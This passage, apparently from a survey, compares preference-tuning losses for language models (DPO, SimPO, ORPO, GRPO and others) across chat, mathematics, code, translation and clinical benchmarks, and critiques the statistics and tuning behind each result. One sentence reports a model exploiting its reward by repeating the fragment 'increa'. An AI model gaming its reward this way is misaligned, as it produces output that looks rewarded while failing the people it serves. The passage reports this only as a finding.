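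Scores this high also make it hard to tell whether one loss is better than another. People might still notice differences between summaries from models trained with different losses, but comparing the summaries with references that nearly every model beats would not reveal those differences.

### Chat scores for Llama and Mistral

The chat tests were harder. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates with the standard deviations that Gorbatovski and colleagues report. Arena-Hard is a set of demanding user prompts on which an LLM rater again compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Its figures are win rates with confidence intervals. All values are percentages.

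| Loss | 3B: AlpacaEval 2 | 3B: Arena-Hard | 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | 8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 1.4 (1.0–1.8) | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) |
| DPO | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 6.8 (5.8–7.7) | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | 11.2 ± 0.6 | 6.8 (5.8–7.9) | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | 10.6 ± 0.4 | 6.4 (5.4–7.5) | 27.7 ± 0.8 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | 10.7 ± 0.5 | 6.6 (5.6–7.7) | 28.3 ± 0.7 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) |
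| APO-Zero | 10.4 ± 0.5 | 6.0 (5.0–6.9) | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 5.1 (4.4–5.9) | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 4.8 (3.9–5.7) | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 5.1 (4.2–6.0) | 20.8 ± 0.8 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) |

On Llama 3.2 3B, all eight losses roughly doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score and finished within 1.1 points of each other. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points more on Arena-Hard. No pairwise loss was clearly the best. ORPO came first on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO on Arena-Hard, with overlapping intervals.

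Response length explains part of ORPO's apparent lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO's raw win rate was 28.6% against DPO's 23.7%, but this 4.9-point gap shrinks to 1.4 points after adjusting for length.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the grouping with a permutation test, which calculates how often randomly labelling four of the eight losses "pairwise" and the other four "pointwise" would produce a gap between the group averages at least as large as the real one. There are 70 ways to assign the labels. On the 8B model, the real assignment gives the largest gap on every measure, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, which is the lowest p-value possible in this test.

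This p-value measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are. On the 3B model, Arena-Hard also gives p = 0.014, although the gap is only 1.4 points. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 gap on the same model is 0.5 points, with p = 0.057.

The reported scores are also the best from a search in which Gorbatovski and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval 2 itself. This inflates every loss's score, and a loss with more attempts has more chances of a lucky one. But the standard grids for the 8B model had 7 to 24 combinations for each pairwise loss and 24 to 36 for each pointwise loss, so uneven searching should have helped the pointwise group. Averaging each loss's three best settings gives the same grouping, though ORPO, whose top score came from an unusually good run, falls from first to last among the pairwise losses, with 25.7%.

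The best evidence for the grouping may be that it reappeared in later experiments. The 2025 version of the paper covered only the two Llama models. The final version added Mistral 7B, and every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both chat tests. The margin could be very thin, though. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, SimPO scored 23.1% and Cal-DPO 22.5%. When a different rater, Kimi K2.5, graded the Llama 8B models on MT-Bench, all four pairwise losses also came out ahead, but the lowest pairwise score was 5.22 and the highest pointwise score was 5.16.

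### ORPO works better without its SFT term

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether ORPO benefits from merging SFT with preference training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways, using the dataset's preferred answers for any separate SFT stage.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO from the base model, SFT term included | 14.8% | 8.4% |
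| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Adding an SFT stage before ORPO did not help while ORPO kept its own SFT term. Removing that term, with the separate stage in place, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 10 points and brought ORPO level with DPO. The preference term already rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected from the algebra that the SFT term was redundant, but their results suggest that it was harmful. ASFT improved less, from 14.5% in one stage to 16.4% in two.

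Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of UltraChat used for SFT before preference training and found that 10% of it, about 20,800 dialogues, was enough for every loss to reach at least 95% of its full-data score. The ranking changed at 3%, where ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO but stayed behind DPO and IPO. DPO and IPO both compare the model with a reference, which may help when the starting model is weak.

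### Results that depended on β

The original ORPO and ASFT have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies the log odds; setting it to 1 recovers the original preference term. Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, to within a few points of DPO's. Without it, ASFT would have scored about 44% and seemed far worse than DPO.

On the Llama 8B chat test, tuning β added 3.5 points to ORPO's score and 8.3 to ASFT's. At β = 1, ORPO would have scored 24.8%, below DPO's 26.8%. A paper that tuned DPO but left ORPO's β at 1 could therefore have accurately reported that DPO beat ORPO, while a paper that tuned both could have accurately reported the reverse.

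No single default β would have suited DPO in every setting either. Its best β was 0.05 for summaries, 0.01 for chat on Llama 3B and 0.003 for chat on Llama 8B, the last being less than a thirtieth of the common value of 0.1. A study that fixes β at 0.1 therefore partly tests how well that value suits each loss and model.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues begin their explanation with the fact that shifting both scores equally leaves a pairwise loss unchanged. The same shift changes a pointwise loss, so training with a pointwise loss also optimises the overall level of the scores for each prompt.

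Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. With β = 1, a logistic pairwise loss is 0.127. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss doesn't change, but an ASFT-style pointwise loss drops from 1.362 to 0.627. The shift cuts the pointwise loss by more than half, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order by the same margin.

For some prompts, all the answers score high, and for others they all score low. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this prompt bias and suggest that pointwise training uses part of the model's capacity to remove it. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to do this and still rank answers well. On a very hard task, it has too little to rank well with either kind of loss. Pairwise losses should then have an advantage only at intermediate difficulty, which is where the researchers place Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on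 UltraFeedback.

The researchers tested this on an artificial task. They generated 2,000 prompts, each with two answers of known quality, and raised both answers' scores by 0.9 on about half of the prompts. They then trained small neural networks to rank the answers and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Without the added bias, all the losses produced equally good rankings at every network size. With it, the losses were hard to tell apart in networks with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did best with three, and the gap closed with more than four.

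Support for the theory was more mixed in the trained language models. On Llama 8B, scores under pairwise losses varied more from prompt to prompt, as the theory predicts, but Llama 3B showed no consistent pattern for either chat or summaries. This measurement also can't show that removing prompt bias causes the model to lose ranking ability. The researchers further weakened their case by classifying tasks as easy, intermediate or hard after seeing the gaps. The close results on summaries can be explained without a theory about capacity, because most models were already winning over 90% of comparisons.

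It is also unclear from the theory whether prompt bias is worth removing. The freedom that a pairwise loss allows supposedly saves capacity, but it also lets the probability of a good answer fall.

### Mathematics without an LLM rater

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They took Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, ran SFT on a related set, and then trained them on 52,864 pairs of step-by-step solutions. They tested the models on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

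| Loss | 7B: six-test average | 14B: six-test average | 14B: GSM8K | 14B: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2 | 24.0 | 71.6 | 40.1 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 32.8 | 87.3 | 54.7 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 32.3 | 86.6 | 54.2 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 31.5 | 85.9 | 54.5 |
| ORPO | 29.7 | 32.8 | 86.9 | 55.0 |
| APO-Zero | 28.4 | 30.8 | 87.2 | 50.5 |
| NCA | 28.6 | 30.8 | 86.9 | 50.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 29.4 | 31.0 | 87.6 | 51.2 |
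| ASFT | 29.0 | 30.8 | 83.9 | 51.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, the average scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlap. At 14 billion, every pairwise loss has a higher average than every pointwise one, but SimPO leads Cal-DPO by only half a point. The separation is much clearer on MATH500, where the closest pair is 3 points apart. Cal-DPO did best on GSM8K. No model solved more than 2.5% of the AIME problems, too few to distinguish the losses. This pattern fits the idea that differences appear at intermediate difficulty, although a test that is too easy or too hard would hide differences whatever their cause.

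The researchers also tested two other formulas for scoring an answer, each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. This isolates the form of the loss better than comparing DPO with NCA, which differ in several ways. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2% with the score from the AlphaPO method, and 28.4% and 27.5% with a score based on forward KL divergence. The pairwise versions also led at 7 billion parameters, by 0.3 points or less.

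### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered more methods with less precise measurements. The researchers tested seventeen algorithms on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, in over 3,500 training runs. The tasks were TL;DR and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Each algorithm had a grid of three settings, usually with three values each. They chose the best runs by reward and by word overlap with reference texts, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare those runs' outputs with the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

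The study includes online methods. REINFORCE raises the probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward, usually after subtracting a baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to a prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. These are some of the win rates over the SFT model:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
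| DPO, with new preferences during training | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n cloning as the consistent top performers, but IPO was no better than the SFT model on dialogue. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so GRPO's lead over DPO on summaries could be due to chance. IPO's 18-point drop between tasks is much less likely to be.

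The rater adds uncertainty. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at about 70%, and errors at that rate can hide real differences between methods. Some models had also learned to exploit the reward. One answered a post about a relationship by repeating the fragment "increa" until its reply ended.

DPO's good result here is only weak evidence about offline DPO, because this version collected new preferences as the model learned. Its β also seems to mean something different from the β in the published DPO formula. The best β for summaries was 0, which would fix the published loss at 0.693 and prevent any learning. The paper describes β as a weight that keeps the model close to the SFT model.

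The search also covered a limited range of settings. For DPO, REINFORCE and several other methods, the best learning rate was usually the lowest one tested, so a lower rate might have improved them. RSO's third setting, the number of samples rejected per round, went no higher than 8, whereas Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt. RSO's lower score on summaries therefore does not contradict their result.

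### Where the two studies agree, and the missing human raters

In both studies, well-tuned DPO ranks at or near the top, and the choice among the leading methods matters less than the settings. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) similarly found that none of 20 variants significantly outperformed DPO. The two larger studies also give reason to doubt Saeidi and colleagues' ranking of KTO above DPO. KTO trailed DPO by 10 points or more in Spangher and colleagues' tests, and its close relative APO-Zero trailed DPO on Llama 8B.

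The second study gives less support for an advantage of pairwise losses. KTO beat IPO on dialogue, and SLiC, which compares answers in pairs, was close to the bottom on summaries. The models were small and the scores noisy, so these results don't refute the finding of Gorbatovski and colleagues, but they don't replicate it either.

Neither study asked people to rate the answers. This is a particular problem for the chat results, because GPT models supplied both the training labels and the test scores. Pairwise losses may therefore train a model to match GPT-4's preferences better without matching people's preferences any better. The mathematics results make it unlikely that this explains the whole advantage, but getting the final number right is little evidence that a model's chat answers are clear or useful.

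Human raters could settle this by comparing answers from, for example, the tuned DPO and APO-Zero models on the same prompts. If they preferred DPO's answers 55% of the time, a study would need roughly 800 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

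## Comparisons on mathematics and specialised tasks

Scores on mathematics tasks do not depend on raters' tastes, which are one source of doubt about the chat results. But the program that checks an answer must first extract it from the reply, and in the broadest recent comparison, which method ranks first depends on the extraction rule.

### A ranking that reversed with model size

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in about 240 runs. All runs used the same codebase (OXRL), optimiser and learning rate. All models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints and trained on problems from GSM8K's training set. SFT trained the models on the dataset's worked solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the models' own attempts.

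The table gives the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model solved. Under strict matching, a number counts only if it follows the expected marker. Flexible matching takes the last number in the reply.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
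| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO (online) | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. SFT was the best offline method at the smaller size but barely improved on the starting model at the larger one. Li concludes that results on small models do not predict which method will perform best on larger ones, and advises developers to test at the size they will deploy. The advice is sensible, but the reversal in rankings is weaker than it looks.

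Formatting explains part of these results. The 3B starting model solved 62.9% of the problems under flexible matching but only 10.7% under strict matching, so it usually found the answer but didn't present it in the required format. SFT and DPO each raised the model's score under strict matching but lowered it by about 20 points under flexible matching.

With flexible matching, SimPO scores below DPO at both model sizes, by 7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 4 points at 7 billion. At the larger size, SimPO falls to fourth of five and DPO ranks first. Li says SimPO produces unusually well-formatted answers. But a strict score can exceed a flexible one only if some replies give the right answer after the marker and then end on a different number, so the SimPO model probably kept writing after it answered.

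SFT still falls from first to last when the matching rule changes. One explanation is that a model that already solves three-quarters of the GSM8K test may learn little from the dataset's short human solutions. Another is that the SFT training may have been too weak. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate.

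Li trained the 3B model with and without LoRA to rule it out as the cause of the reversal, and found almost no difference. However, SimPO scored 6.90% in both cases, and SFT scored 18.04% both with LoRA and in its original full run. Exact ties for two of the three methods would be an odd coincidence if the runs were separate.

### SimPO at an unusual setting

Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. SimPO's loss sets a target margin of γ/β between the average log probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers. With γ = 0.5, a β of 2 gives a margin of 0.25, which means the chosen answer's tokens are on average about 1.3 times as probable as the rejected answer's. A β of 0.1 gives a margin of 5, or a factor of about 150.

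Almost no pair will ever reach such a lead, so the loss keeps driving the lead up. If β is 2, a pair's weight in training falls to 29% of its value at a lead of 0 once the chosen answer leads by 1. If β is 0.1, it falls only to 96%. Li writes that the DPO variants ran at their published default settings, but the setting used for SimPO was not its published default. SimPO's poor scores at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters are therefore evidence about one bad setting, and only weak evidence about the loss.

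Chance also affects these comparisons. Li discovered that, because of a bug, most runs had received the training data in the same order regardless of the random seed. After fixing it, Li repeated the main runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter runs were not repeated, so each method effectively has only one run at that size. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion is within the error expected from the choice of test problems.

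### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also ran DPO and 19 alternatives five times each on the 1.5B model. Testing 19 differences at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.26%. At that threshold, no alternative scored significantly higher than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. SimPO scored significantly lower, at 38.2%.

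ORPO scored 53.9% (p = 0.013) and DPOP 53.6% (p = 0.019), both about 4 points above DPO. These could be real improvements that the experiment was too small to confirm. DPO's score varied by 2.3 points from run to run, and with five runs per method and such a strict significance threshold, the test could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 8 points or more. The runs may also not have been fully independent, because 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses on all five seeds.

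Li estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point, compared with 50 for model size. The experiment supports the weaker claim that no variant beats DPO by a wide margin on this task without tuning. Tuning can matter as much as the choice of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that changing β moved ORPO from below DPO to above it.

### Testing away from the training task

On GSM8K, the best of five methods scored 19.3 points higher than the worst at 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems, the same models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Averaged across three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, the scores of six trained models were within 0.47 points of each other and within 0.3 points of the starting model's score.

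Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't show that all methods teach competition mathematics equally well, because none of these models was trained on MATH. The scores also have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so SimPO's rise to second place on MATH is not meaningful.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, focused on transfer, training Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on preferences from one domain and testing them on another. The three shifts were from Reddit to news summaries, from engineering to cooking questions, and from cybercrime requests to requests involving violence. They compared SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO with the online methods PPO and GRPO. These tasks have no answer key, so an LLM rater, GPT-5-nano, compared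 summaries and answers with human-written reference texts, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged unsafe replies.

The table shows Llama's win rates on summaries. Diversity is one minus the average similarity in meaning between 16 summaries of the same news article.

| Training | Reddit | News | Diversity on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
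| SFT, then KTO on Reddit | 81.1% | 51.1% | 0.41 |
| SFT, then ORPO on Reddit | 61.0% | 35.3% | 0.32 |
| SFT, then PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | 0.21 |
| SFT, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| SFT on a teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then DPO on the teacher's summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07 |

DPO and GRPO did equally well on news, but DPO's win rate fell by 31.8 points from Reddit to news and GRPO's by only 3.8, because DPO had gained far more on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from DPO's larger fall that offline methods over-specialise. For a developer who cares about the new domain, however, the relevant comparison is between the two methods' win rates on news.

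Data from the target domain helped most. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote new summaries of news articles. These served as the chosen answers, and the original human summaries served as the rejected ones. Training the smaller model to imitate the new summaries raised its win rate on news to 83.4%, while DPO, which also used the rejected summaries, reached 78.5%.

The resulting summaries were less varied, however. About 10% followed one of the teacher's stock patterns, which opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human summaries. SFT lost as much diversity as DPO, KTO and ORPO did, so the cause was probably the teacher's data rather than the loss. GRPO kept more diversity, at 0.25. The win rates did not reflect the problem because the rater judged one summary at a time, and each was fluent.

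The standard rater also did not penalise models trained on engineering data for answering cooking questions in an engineer's style. When Karouzos and colleagues told the rater to consider whether the style suited cooking advice, the win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

OLMo scored 95.6% for safety on requests involving violence after SFT on the teacher's replies, but DPO on pairs built from those replies cut the score to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. DPO's drop resembles the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement. KTO's learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's, which may explain its stability. ORPO used the same learning rate as DPO, but its loss includes an SFT term that keeps up the probability of the chosen answer.

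### Correct solutions alone, or wrong ones too

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning seems to be enough when the accepted answers are better than what the model usually writes and cover the problems it still gets wrong. Rejected answers are more useful when further imitation would help little, as with Olmo 3, which improved with DPO but not with more SFT.

Coverage is the main weakness of a single round of sampling. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used a task in which the model had to filter and transform a range of integers and report one number. Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions from Qwen3-4B-Base for each of 100 training problems of mixed difficulty, then fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Accuracy on 300 test problems rose from 67.3% to 69.6%, which is within the variation Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on a different machine. GRPO reached 78.8% with the same problems and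 the same number of samples.

Most of the 7,961 accepted solutions were for easy problems, and only 595 were for problems in the hardest third. On hard test problems, the fine-tuned model did no better than the starting model, which scored 29%, while GRPO raised the score to 58%. Capping the number of solutions per problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

GRPO learns from wrong answers, but it also takes fresh samples 300 times during training. To separate the two effects, Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection sampling on a subset of 73 problems, drawing new solutions from the updated model each time. This closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on that subset. The rest of the lead could come from the wrong answers, the more frequent sampling or GRPO's higher learning rate.

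Imitation does well when there are many more problems and answers are constantly resampled. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a pool of about 860,000 problems, using methods that are not strictly offline. On three mathematics tests, the imitation method RAFT averaged 52.3%, DPO with regularly refreshed pairs 48.8% and GRPO 56.3%. RAFT's lead over DPO came almost entirely from one test, Minerva Math, where it scored 40.8% to DPO's 31.2%. A version of RAFT that corrects for slightly outdated samples averaged 56.1% across the three tests.

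Xiong and colleagues found that training on a problem hurt the model when every sampled answer was wrong, and that GRPO's advantage over a simpler online method came largely from skipping such problems. RAFT, an imitation method, improved faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for an offline comparison. The study used three Qwen models to sample eight solutions to each of 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from NuminaMath, a larger collection. SFT trained the models to imitate the datasets' own solutions, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained them to imitate the model's correct ones. RIFT, the paper's new method, adds a small penalty on the wrong ones. The scores are average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

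| Model and training problems | Correct samples | Start | SFT | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 66% | 22.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 71% | 29.0 | 28.4 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 85% | 29.5 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 35% | 22.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
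| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 33% | 29.0 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 64% | 29.5 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

Imitating the model's own correct solutions beat imitating the datasets' solutions in all six rows. Neither rejection sampling nor DPO was consistently better, and the share of correct samples did not predict which would do better. The choice did matter on the MATH test, where the 1.5B model trained on MATH problems scored 37.2% with rejection sampling and 50.3% with DPO.

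However, RIFT used an unusual version of DPO that paired each sampled solution with the dataset's solution and preferred the sample whenever it was correct. In those pairs, the rejected solution was also correct. For Qwen3 on MATH, 85% of the samples were correct, so the model mostly learned to prefer its own style to the textbook's. DPO's scores are therefore weak evidence about the value of wrong answers.

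RIFT scored 1.8 to 11.4 points higher than rejection sampling, but the two methods also differed in learning rate and software, which may explain part of the lead. RIFT's penalty is proportional to the probability of the whole wrong solution. For a 200-token solution in which each token has a 90% probability, that is less than one in a billion, so the penalty would hardly affect training unless the code applies it token by token. The paper also contains a copying error in a second set of results, where one row repeats another model's scores exactly.

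Some of the gains may come from clearer final answers rather than better mathematics. As a control, Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward for stating a final answer clearly, whether or not it was right. Average accuracy over eight random samples rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any single round of rejection sampling achieved, but accuracy on the model's most probable answer fell slightly. The RIFT results in the table above are all sampled accuracies, so better formatting could account for part of every improvement.

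### Code

SFT alone seems to be enough for training models to write code that passes tests. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) ranked human and model-written solutions to programming problems by their performance on test cases. They trained six models of up to 7 billion parameters in three ways: SFT on the best solution to each problem, DPO on pairs of the best and worst solutions, and SFT followed by DPO. They counted each of 500 test problems as solved if any of a model's five attempts passed all the tests. The 7B Qwen coder solved 20.8% of the problems before this training, 27.0% after SFT, 25.4% after DPO and 25.8% after both. Adding DPO after SFT did not raise the pass rate of any of the six models.

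Yin and colleagues expected DPO to help on tasks where nobody knows the best solution, such as writing fast code, because it can move probability towards solutions better than those in the data. Their results only weakly support this. Adding DPO raised the share of problems with a correct and efficient solution by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for four of the six models, which is one or two problems out of 500, and lowered it by 0.2 and 2.6 points for the other two. However, among solutions that passed the tests, the proportion that were efficient rose for five of the six models.

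A coding agent's failed attempt is rarely wrong from start to finish. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coder on a stronger agent's attempts to repair software, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. With 5,000 successful attempts, the model fixed 30.9% of the bugs. Adding 5,000 failed attempts lowered that to 28.5%. When an LLM critic marked the harmful steps in the failed attempts and training skipped them, the score rose to 32.2%.

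The 1.3-point gain is only slightly larger than the average difference of 1.1 points between two training runs of the same model with different random seeds. The critic was also unreliable, catching only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful. When Slinko and colleagues also skipped steps labelled harmful in the successful attempts, the score fell to 29.4%, which is hard to explain if those steps were harmful. Perhaps more surprisingly, training on failed attempts alone, with nothing removed, raised the model's score from 7.0% to about 28%. Evidently the model mostly needed to learn how to work as an agent, which it can learn almost as well from failed attempts as from successful ones.

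### Translation and clinical text

In translation, the choice between preference losses made little difference. *M²PO* (2025) reports two automatic quality scores on WMT23, the 2023 edition of a yearly translation competition. DPO scored 96.9 and 88.5, SimPO 97.1 and 88.7, and CPO 97.1 and 88.6. Using the same losses in the paper's own framework, which learns from multiple pairs, raised scores by 0.6 to 1.1 points, more than any switch between losses. These results cannot show whether rejected translations are needed, and Gulcehre and colleagues had already improved translations by imitation alone.

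The clearest gains from adding DPO are in medicine. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT on reference answers, then with DPO. They scored some of the tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Llama: start, SFT, DPO | Mistral: start, SFT, DPO |
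|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Open-ended medical exam questions | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summaries of hospital stays (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who should answer a message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

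SFT was enough for recognising infections, where the rule was explicit and left almost no room for improvement. The exam questions provide the strongest evidence for DPO, because physicians graded the answers and two of them agreed 97% of the time. The summaries provide weaker evidence, because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results, so the models may simply have learned to write like GPT-4.

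DPO always started from the best SFT model, so it had more training than SFT alone. Savage and colleagues set the length of each run by when the validation error levelled off, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have closed the gap. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

They suggest that seeing wrong answers gives the model a deeper understanding of complex tasks. That could be true of the exam questions, where each rejected answer was a plausible wrong option, but it can't explain Llama's improvement from 0.58 to 0.74 on the patient messages. Each message went to either a physician or a medical assistant, so the correct label already implied the rejected one. The improvement must have come from the DPO loss or the additional training.

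## Experiments that change the data instead of the loss

In the clinical study, the training data for DPO included a wrong answer to every question and the data for SFT did not, so the two methods differed in their data as well as their loss. Most comparisons similarly change both. Several research groups have tried to measure the effect of the data by keeping the loss the same, usually DPO, and changing the training pairs.

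### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Before DPO, the model's average score across six categories of benchmark was 56.8. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 61.0, while training on votes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare two models' answers, lowered it to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. The number of pairs mattered little, as HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave 58.0 and Anthropic's dialogues, with 158,530, gave 58.1.

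They then ran PPO on five of the datasets, with a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO. PPO scored higher than DPO on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. DPO's scores across the same five datasets spanned 6.3 points. Compared with DPO, PPO did best on coding, where it averaged 2.9 points more, and worst on truthfulness, where it averaged 2.5 points less. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods scored within a point of each other on safety.

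Even the 0.7 points may not be entirely due to the algorithm. PPO is an online method, so the two methods shared their labels but not all of their data.

Reward models made the least difference. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling, from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but raised PPO's average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of PPO's increase came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

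Ivison and colleagues conclude that data matters most, then the algorithm, then the reward model. This ranking depends partly on what they varied, since scores will differ more among 14 datasets of very uneven quality than between two good algorithms. A developer already using UltraFeedback would have gained 1.2 points by switching to PPO and nothing by switching to any of the other 13 datasets.

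### Human pairs against the model's own samples

*RS-DPO* tests a narrower change, replacing a dataset's original pairs with pairs of the model's own answers. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 9,000 conversations, then sampled 16 answers to each of 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpful dialogues. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The method considers all 120 possible pairs for each prompt and keeps those with a large enough gap in reward. In the main setting, the gap must be at least about 1.7, which corresponds to an 85% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins under the Bradley-Terry formula.

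GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench and on 300 questions from the first version of AlpacaEval.

| Training | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Imitating the best sample | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| DPO, original human pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| DPO, best against random sample | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
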